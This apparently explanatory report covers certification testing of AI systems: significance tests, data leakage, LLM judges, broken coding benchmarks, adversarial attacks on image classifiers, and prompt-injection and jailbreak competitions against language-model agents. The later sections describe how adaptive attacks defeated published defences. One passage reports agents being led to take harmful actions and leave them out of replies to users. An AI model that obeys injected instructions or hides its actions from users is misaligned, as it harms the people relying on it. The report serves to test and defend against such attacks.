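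> Null hypothesis: *a* ≤ 0.90
> Alternative: *a* > 0.90

The white paper states both hypotheses in terms of the observed accuracy, which must be a slip, because no statistical test is needed to establish that an observed 94 is more than 90.

The p-value is the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least this well by chance. For 94 correct answers out of 100, it is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 94, 95 and so on up to 100 correct answers:

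> p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), for k = 94 to 100, which is about 0.117

Assessors commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a system that does not exceed the minimum. Since 0.117 is more than 0.05, the evidence is too weak and the system does not pass. With 188 correct answers out of 200, the observed accuracy is still 94 per cent, but p falls to 0.032 and the system passes.

The failure at 100 samples does not show that the system is bad. A system with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would pass the 100-sample test only 28 per cent of the time and the 200-sample test 58 per cent of the time. It would need roughly 300 samples to have a four-in-five chance of passing. A small sample therefore mainly hurts makers of good products, which gives them a reason to pay for a bigger one.

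For rare conditions, a bigger sample can be very expensive to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the skin-lesion classifier flags more than 95 per cent of melanomas, the laboratory would need 59 melanomas in the test even if the classifier missed none. If the classifier's true rate is 97 per cent, the laboratory needs about 600 melanomas to give it a four-in-five chance of passing. At one melanoma in 200 photographs, it would have to collect about 120,000 photographs. The laboratory could save work by searching the practices' records for melanomas, since harmless moles do not affect this metric. But it would also have to find melanomas that the family doctor first overlooked, or the sample would contain too many easy cases.

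### Testing ten requirements at once

A real assessment has many requirements, and each additional test increases the chance that a system passes at least one by luck. Suppose a system sits exactly at the minimum on ten requirements, so that it should pass none of them, and the assessor tests each at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the probability that the system passes at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. At 0.5 per cent per test, the probability of at least one false pass drops to 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9 per cent. However, the correction also makes each test harder to pass. In the example with 200 samples, the system would need 191 correct answers instead of 188.

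Schweighofer and colleagues want the 5 per cent limit to cover all the requirements together. Whether this is necessary depends on how people use the results. If a body certifies only systems that pass all ten tests, a system that falls short on one requirement must still pass that test by chance, so the risk of a wrongful certificate stays at or below 5 per cent without any correction. The correction does benefit a clinic that looks up one of the ten results, such as the one for patients over 70.

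Retesting is more worrying because a maker could submit ten slightly different versions of an inadequate classifier, each tested on fresh data, and sell whichever one passed. The chance of at least one passing would again be up to 40 per cent, and a clinic that saw only the certificate would not know about the failures. A certification scheme can prevent this by counting all of a maker's attempts and making the test stricter each time.

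### When the answers leak into training

These calculations assume that the system has never encountered the test data. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes the usual precaution. Developers divide their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set reserved for the final measurement. If information from the test set reaches the model or its developers earlier, which researchers call data leakage, the score will be too high.

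Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017 in which researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 80 per cent of the images to training and 20 per cent to validation. Many patients had several X-rays, so the same people appeared in both sets, and the network could use features of a patient's body that it had memorised. In later versions of the work, the researchers kept each patient's images in the same set, and the network performed worse.

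Leakage can also come from data collection. In another of their examples, recordings of different bird species come from sources that compress sound differently, and a model learns to recognise the file format instead of the song. A skin-lesion classifier could similarly learn to distinguish cameras if its melanoma images came from a hospital's camera and its images of harmless moles came from patients' phones. Developers can also leak information during routine preparation, for instance by using the whole dataset to choose the model's features before setting the test data aside.

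A significance test cannot detect any of this. Adding more leaked images only lowers the p-value and makes the result look more convincing. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend looking for single features that predict the answer suspiciously well and being sceptical of results that look too good. Collecting new data from practices that supplied none to the maker is a stronger safeguard, and the requirement for the skin-lesion classifier demands it. Even then, the laboratory has to account for multiple photographs of the same patient. Two hundred photographs of 50 patients contain less information than 200 photographs of 200 patients, because the classifier tends to get a patient's pictures all right or all wrong, and the binomial test above would treat them as independent.

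### Measuring a system that writes its answers

The refund assistant's answers are free text and vary, so testing it requires further methods, which are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from Europe, North America, Asia, Africa and Australia, has since published advice for outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026).

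One recommendation is to run every test item several times, because a language model's outputs can vary even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. This is partly because of how the provider's computers group requests. The tester must then decide how to combine the runs. Suppose the assistant decides a particular refund request correctly 80 per cent of the time and the tester submits it five times. The probability that at least one answer is right is 99.97 per cent, that most are right 94 per cent, and that all five are right 33 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Each customer gets only one answer, so the average of 80 per cent describes the service best, although a fraudster who can try many times needs only one wrong answer.

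To estimate more precisely how an assistant will handle new messages, a tester needs more test questions, and repeating the same ones is no substitute. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 work on the statistics of benchmarks, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The shop needs the second figure, because next month's customers will write new messages. Suppose the assistant always handles 90 of 100 test messages correctly and always mishandles the other 10. If the tester runs each message 50 times and treats the 5,000 results as independent, the standard error appears to be 0.4 percentage points, but it is actually about 3 points because the tester has sampled only 100 messages.

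Repeated runs show what kind of errors a system makes. NIST compared two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent each time a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others. An assistant with this pattern may lack a rule about, say, gift vouchers, and its vendor can look for the gap. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, the models were less consistent when a question was repeated. An assistant with this pattern treats identical customers differently, which a shop may find harder to defend even if the average score is the same. Princeton University researchers similarly told NIST, in comments on its draft, that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and asked for reliability to be a separate objective. They based this on more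 than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models, and describe their findings as preliminary.

Vendors can also leak test data into a language-model product without training the model. An engineer who rewrites the assistant's instructions until it does well on 300 test messages has fitted the instructions to those messages. The Network's guidance therefore recommends using separate items for adjusting the system and for the final measurement. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent for the final measurement, but notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. For a certificate, the number of items needed in the final test should be set first, because that test determines the verdict.

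### The grader makes mistakes too

A simple program can check whether the assistant paid a refund that the shop's policy forbids. It cannot easily check whether a written reply explained the policy correctly, because many replies could be correct. Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model to grade the replies against a written marking scheme. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare the model's grades with those of human graders on a representative sample.

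A judge can make two kinds of error, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats it much like a medical test. Its sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong replies that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *a*, the judge will accept this share of all replies:

> accepted share = *a* × sensitivity + (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity)

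Suppose the assistant answers 86 per cent of messages correctly, and the judge accepts 99 per cent of correct replies but rejects only 60 per cent of wrong ones. The judge will accept 0.86 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.40, or 90.7 per cent, of all replies, so the assistant will seem to meet a 90 per cent minimum that it actually misses. Testing more messages makes a false pass more likely, because the p-value is calculated from the judge's acceptance rate rather than the assistant's true accuracy, and it tends to shrink as the sample grows.

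If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation for *a* gives back the 86 per cent. To estimate the rates, people and the judge have to grade the same replies, which adds uncertainty. If people grade 200 of the assistant's replies, only about 28 will be wrong, too few to tell a specificity of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent. A specificity of 50 per cent would give a corrected accuracy of 83 per cent, and one of 70 per cent would give 88 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore proposes confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the test and the human-graded set.

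A judge's error rates may also change from one product to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction worked out on one model's replies can fail on another's, and that small sets of human-graded replies make corrections unstable. A judge might, for example, catch clumsy mistakes but miss fluent ones. A laboratory comparing two refund assistants should therefore have people grade a sample from each. All of this treats the human grades as correct, so the shop's staff have to agree beforehand on how to settle disagreements about grades.

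### When the test itself is wrong

Even a grader that only runs code can be wrong if its checks are badly written. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the program, and then hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three per problem, to remove unfair ones. It became a standard measure of progress in AI programming.

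OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required implementation details that were not in the problem description. For example, one test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

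The 59.4 per cent covers only the audited problems, which makes it about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Because OpenAI picked problems that its model had trouble with, the audit was much better suited to finding tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones. The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. The models had probably seen those tasks in training, which is a second reason to distrust high scores.

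OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found faults in 200 tasks (27.4 per cent), and human engineers found them in 249 (34.1 per cent). This time the errors clearly went in both directions, since some tests rejected correct programs and others covered so little that incomplete ones passed. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, and its score doesn't show how it would do on a sound test.

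OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, but it published specific faulty tests from SWE-bench Verified that other engineers can check, and the second audit also cast doubt on its models' successes. Several experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified without catching all the faulty tests. Somebody must therefore assess a test before using it to certify a product. If 5 per cent of the items reject correct answers, a flawless assistant will score 95 per cent and fail a requirement of 97 per cent.

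Keeping test data secret would at least stop models from learning the answers. NIST started a voluntary programme of this kind in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the institute tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). However, a vendor who fails a secret test cannot tell whether the product or the test was at fault, whereas outside engineers can look for faults in a public benchmark. A certification body that uses a secret test therefore needs people who did not write it to review the items, and an appeal procedure that lets someone independent examine the items a product failed.

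## Measuring adversarial robustness by attack

The statistical tests that Schweighofer and colleagues describe assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of those the system will receive in use. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs deliberately. The medical practice that earns money from referrals, for example, can alter a photograph repeatedly until the classifier's score crosses the threshold, and then submit that version. To find out how well the classifier resists this kind of manipulation, a laboratory has to attack it too, but there might always be a better attack that the laboratory didn't try.

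### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

The laboratory starts from a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the most common one for image classifiers. The attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the network's parameters and internal computations, may change every pixel slightly, and wants the classifier to give any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and may change by at most 8. Researchers chose limits small enough that the correct label should not change.

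Call the original photograph x, its correct label y and the classifier f. The attacker looks for an altered photograph x′ that solves this problem:

> maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here ε is the largest change allowed, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label. A developer trains the network by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to increase it. With white-box access, a program can calculate which change raises the loss fastest (the gradient), take a small step in that direction, trim the change to any value that exceeds ε, and repeat.

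Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. A picture it mislabels without any attack counts as wrong, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network from 2018 that labels 87.1 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An attack that could only submit pictures and read the resulting scores reduced its accuracy to 53.1 per cent, and a set of attacks that also used the network's internals reduced it to 44.0 per cent.

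If the skin-lesion classifier runs on its maker's servers, the maker can reasonably argue that only the first kind of attack matters, because a medical practice sees only the app. If it runs on the phone, somebody may be able to extract the network, and the white-box figure becomes the relevant one. The practice could also go beyond tiny changes of colour by cropping, brightening or rotating the photograph. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

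### Why a failed attack proves little

Nobody can calculate the exact robust accuracy of a large network in practice. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Laboratories therefore attack the network and count the pictures it still classifies correctly.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack then alters 300 of those 900 so that it labels them wrongly. Each altered picture proves a failure, since anyone can run the classifier on it and see the wrong label. The other 600 have only withstood this attack, so robust accuracy on the test pictures is at most 60 per cent. A better attack might succeed on 500 of those 600, which would lower it to 10 per cent. Measuring robust accuracy by attack always gives an upper bound. Robustness proofs give lower bounds, though Croce and colleagues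 note that these are often far too low.

This is awkward for certification because requirements usually set a minimum. If the classifier has to reach 70 per cent, the laboratory can fail it based on the 300 pictures. But if the requirement is only 50 per cent, the same measurement doesn't prove that the classifier meets it.

Random testing does not solve the problem. If a system fails in 1 per cent of cases, the probability of seeing no failure in 300 random trials is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, so a tester who sees none can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That result is useful for ordinary use, but less so when an attacker chooses the input. If an attacker may move each colour value of a mole photograph by up to 2 levels, nearly all of the values can take five settings, and the number of permitted versions of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph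 has about 105,000 digits. If one version in a billion crosses the referral threshold, a test of 300 random versions will almost certainly miss them all, even though an enormous number exist and the attacker needs to find only one.

Statistics can account for the choice of photographs. Suppose the laboratory attacks a random sample of 200 photographs of harmless moles that the classifier normally clears, and pushes four of them over the threshold. If the attack worked on 5 per cent of all such photographs, it would succeed four times or fewer in only 2.6 per cent of samples. The laboratory can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this attack works on fewer than 5 per cent. That confidence level does not account for the choice of attack, and no calculation could, because nobody can draw a random sample that includes attacks not yet invented.

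### How published defences fared

In 2020, two groups re-examined defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences and showed how much difference a better attack makes.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test classifiers without needing an expert to adjust it. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. Three are white-box, and one uses only the classifier's scores. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 classifiers that always give the same picture the same label. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for 8. One classifier fell from a reported 66.9 per cent to 26.9, and another from 64.3 per cent to zero.

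The developers had mostly attacked their own systems, but with attacks that happened not to work on them. In the most extreme case, one of AutoAttack's four components, used alone, left a classifier with a robust accuracy of 89.5 per cent, while another reduced that to zero. A gradient-following attack can fail for a trivial reason. If a developer multiplies all of a network's internal scores by a large number, every decision stays the same, but the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the tester wrongly records the classifier as robust.

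Using a variety of attacks helps with this, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed that it isn't enough. The paper examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, worked out why the developers' attacks might have failed, and built simpler and stronger ones that got past all thirteen. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent. A detector meant to catch 71.4 per cent of manipulated pictures caught none. Another defence relied on randomness and misclassified even unaltered pictures 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

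The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so we can't estimate what share of all defences would fail from the fact that all thirteen did. Their failure does show that withstanding a developer's sincere attempt at an adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

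Adversarial training held up much better. In this method, the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. The 2018 network with 44.0 per cent robust accuracy used this method, and its developers had reported 47.0 per cent. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences in their comparison were all variations on adversarial training.

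### The standard test for image classifiers

RobustBench publicly ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers rerun the attack themselves rather than rely on developers' figures, and they publish a second column with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found by any method.

They also learned from a defence called k-winners-take-all, whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack measured 18.5 per cent, but its component with the least information, which uses only the classifier's scores, did much better than those with full access. This was a sign that 18.5 per cent was too high. Croce and colleagues restarted one of AutoAttack's components 30 times instead of once and got 7.4 per cent. The classifier that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16 per cent used the same defence. AutoAttack now prints a warning when the component that uses only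 scores does better than those with full access, and the organisers then look for a stronger attack.

RobustBench also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image they label, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. A certification body would have to refuse such products or pay experts to design a separate test for each one.

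With these precautions, the test works well for eligible classifiers. In 2021, AutoAttack measured the leading CIFAR-10 entry's robust accuracy at 66.58 per cent, and the lowest figure from any attack was 66.56 per cent. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

*VanillaBench* also compares robust networks with ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The most recent robust networks come closer to the accuracy of ordinary networks than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. If adversarial training lowered the share of melanomas flagged from 96 to 92 per cent, a family practice with 50 melanomas among its photographs would miss two more, even if nobody attacked the system. Where only a dishonest practice would have a motive to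 attack, checking its referral rate might be cheaper and safer than adversarial training.

Adversarial training also shifts the scores. Croce and colleagues found that most of the classifiers trained against small pixel changes were underconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points, compared with 4 points for an ordinary network. Rescaling the scores removes much of the gap, but a maker who did this would have to reset the 0.30 referral threshold and repeat the performance tests, because the old results would be for a different product.

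### Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack

Attackers target language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a customer's attachment. Researchers call the injection indirect when that material comes from outside the conversation. The refund assistant faces direct attacks from customers in the chat and indirect ones through the documents they upload.

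Text has no natural ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and rewriting a whole message can leave its meaning unchanged. Gradients are also less useful because text consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Many developers have therefore tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks that worked on earlier models.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used large amounts of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

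Defences of every type in the study failed. Two that add or repeat instructions in the prompt let through as few as 1 per cent of attacks from a fixed list but more than 95 per cent of adapted attacks. A model trained to resist known attacks allowed 2 per cent of the original attacks and 96 per cent of adapted ones. Three of the four filters, which are separate programs that screen text for attacks, let through more than 90 per cent of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

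Some of these attackers saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a shop's customers would not, so a vendor could object that they had an unrealistic advantage. But keeping a defence secret gave only limited protection. The automated attack beat one defence that relies on a hidden check 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case studied, even when they got only limited feedback. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants 100 per cent. The human figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a single hired expert would beat the program.

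### What an attack success rate counts

Two other competitions tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a payment system or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, which the company Gray Swan AI held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical assistant with access to patient records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which got an agent to break its rules.

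That is 3.4 per cent of attempts. The paper's own average, which counts user sessions instead, is 12.7 per cent, with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 27.1 per cent for indirect ones. People also managed to produce every targeted kind of rule-breaking in each model. Because these measures count different things, a vendor and a critic could accurately quote very different results.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per kind of rule-breaking, the attacks succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100 per cent for most models.

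*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to get the agent to take a harmful action and leave it out of its final reply, so that the user would not notice. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and several of the developers have since released newer ones.

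The best result was far better than the earlier competition would have led a buyer to expect, although the two used different tasks and definitions of success. But a rate of 0.5 per cent is still too high for the refund assistant. If each attempt by a fraudster succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in 100 chats would be 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent. The requirement set out earlier allows 1 per cent. To meet it, the rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000, and a laboratory would need roughly 30,000 failed attempts in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those the laboratory had hired.

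Attempts are not really independent either, because participants learn what works and reuse it. An average over all attempts mixes early trial and error with later use of a method that works repeatedly. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and participants found no working attack in the other 24. The shop needs to know whether refunds would be among the tasks for which someone finds a working attack.

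The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the conditions, which gives the 8.5 per cent. A shop that pays a fraudulent refund loses the money whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards, so the 16 per cent figure is the relevant one for the shop.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. More skilled attackers with the same information could do better, so the rates are not a mathematical upper bound. The researchers caution against reading them as measures of security in real deployments. They did not study multi-turn attacks, which any customer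 of the shop could try.

### Can a fixed suite of attacks decide conformity?

A fixed suite of attacks would suit a conformance test because it is repeatable. Two laboratories that run AutoAttack on the same classifier will get nearly the same number. Buyers, vendors and small regulators would benefit from a fixed suite as they would from a fixed threshold. A suite also exposes much of the overstatement in robustness claims. Even on k-winners-take-all, where AutoAttack's result was badly wrong, it revealed most of the gap between the claimed 52.4 per cent and the true figure.

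Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. If they are right, a vendor can always pass a fixed test suite with a defence that its attacks happen not to work against. This can happen without dishonesty, since an engineer who tries twenty defences and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select for gaps in the test as well as for real robustness.

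How serious this is depends on whether the suite fixes a procedure or a list of inputs. AutoAttack fixes a procedure, which computes new altered images for each classifier it tests. Most tests of language models fix a list of messages, and a vendor can train the model to refuse those messages without making it any harder to fool with others. Nasr and colleagues found the jump from 2 to 96 per cent in a defence of this kind. The good record of RobustBench, which tests a restricted class of classifiers against small pixel changes, is therefore not evidence in favour of a fixed list of prompts.

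The make-up of a list of attacks can also distort the result. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and retried them on every model. Only 44 came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, but these were by far the most dangerous, working 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. An assistant that failed against all 44 and withstood the rest would still score 98.4 per cent. The list also changed the ranking: Gemini 2.5 Pro had done worst in the live competition by a wide margin, but two other models did worse on the list.

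One response is to replace the suite regularly and add a period of attack by experts. Parts of this already happen. The organisers of the 2025 competition intend to keep their collection as a private leaderboard and update it through later competitions. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates and publish only a small part of their attacks. They give each developer the attacks on its own models, which helps the developer repair its products but means those attacks can no longer serve as an unseen test of its next model.

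Numbered versions make results comparable, provided that buyers compare them only within a version or the laboratory reruns older products on the new one. Expert attack is harder to standardise. In the 2026 competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. A team given twice as long would therefore find about twice as many, and whether a product met a limit such as "no more than five successful attacks" would depend mostly on the length of the contract. Attackers' skill varies even more than the time they are given. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person, so whether an assistant passed could depend on whether the laboratory employed one of those four people.

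A certification scheme can reduce but not eliminate this variation. It could fix the number of expert days, the access the experts get and the number of attempts, and require teams to report all three. It could also have each team first attack a reference system with known weaknesses, and accept only teams that find most of them. Vendors would still have reason to look for the qualifying team they expect to find the fewest weaknesses.

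A successful attack proves the product is vulnerable if it is within the threat model and the laboratory can reproduce it, so it should count against the product whether a suite or a person found it. If neither finds one, the certificate should name the version of the suite, the days of expert attack and the access the attackers had, rather than just call the product robust. Such a certificate would be substantial evidence that an ordinary classifier is robust to small pixel changes. For a language model, the experience with the 12 defences suggests that a clean result on the suite adds little and that most of the evidence has to come from the expert attack.

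A scheme that allowed no successful expert attacks would currently fail every model in both competitions. A vendor who wants to pass therefore has to limit the damage a deceived model can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the decisions that control the agent. In the shop, the payment code could check the order date and amount itself and refuse any refund outside the policy, whatever the assistant requests. A laboratory can test that code like any conventional software. The attack tests would then only have to cover what the code cannot check, such as whether a photograph of a broken vase is genuine.

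## Proving adversarial robustness within stated limits

A robustness proof can show that no attack within stated limits will succeed, which a failed attack cannot show. For example, a laboratory might prove that no change of up to 2 levels in the colour values of a particular mole photograph can raise its score to the referral threshold. Laboratories can get such a guarantee through formal verification, which analyses the network's own calculations, or randomised smoothing, which turns the network into a new classifier by adding noise to its inputs.

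### Propagating bounds and splitting cases

A very small network shows how formal verification works. It takes the brightness of two spots in a photograph, a and b, and calculates

> h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
> h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
> score = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network refers the patient if the score exceeds 3. Both spots in our photograph have brightness 50, so the score is 0. The attacker may change each brightness value by at most 1.

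The verifier starts with the permitted inputs and works forward. Both a and b lie between 49 and 51, so a − b and b − a each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU step, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so the score lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 3, these bounds do not prove that the patient avoids a referral. They are too loose because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be positive.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, h₂ is zero, and if a is smaller than b, h₁ is zero. The score is at most 2 in both cases, and together they cover every permitted input, so the property is proved. If the attacker may change each value by 2, the property is false, and the verifier can show this with the counterexample a = 52 and b = 48, which gives a score of 4.

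Each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 of them, the verifier could face 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, so it often runs out of time without an answer. Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For example, when d = a − b is between −2 and 2, ReLU(d) never rises above the straight line (d + 2)/2, and ReLU(−d) never rises above (−d + 2)/2. The two lines add up to 2, so the verifier can show that the score is at most 2 without splitting.

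### How far the tools get

Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

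The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 per cent) in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which tries an attack and then propagates bounds without case splitting, solved 46 per cent.

The overall figure flatters the winner a little, because almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark with tiny networks. Results on individual benchmarks vary more:

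| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

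These shares do not apply to ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-100, the benchmark's organisers removed pictures that a simple method could already prove safe. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel.

Formal verification is sometimes feasible for networks with far more than a few thousand neurons, as the results for VGG-16 and the CIFAR-100 networks show. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that it is intractable above that size. The worst-case computation does grow explosively, but the proposed limit is far too low as a general rule. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers, which use the same type of design as language models, have the lowest success rate in the table although they are among the smaller networks. The paper is more convincing when it says that this kind of verification needs the model's weights, which a laboratory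 that can only submit photographs does not have.

Verification programs also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and Agate had 955, which its developer partly blames on a late bug. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Since the benchmark's creators had removed most pictures on which an attack could fool the model, a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

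A laboratory could guard against such errors by running two independently written tools. Such tools are becoming easier to produce. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months, and it finished as runner-up, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues have a more ambitious long-term goal of making every tool output its proof in a form that another program can check.

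### Guarantees from random noise

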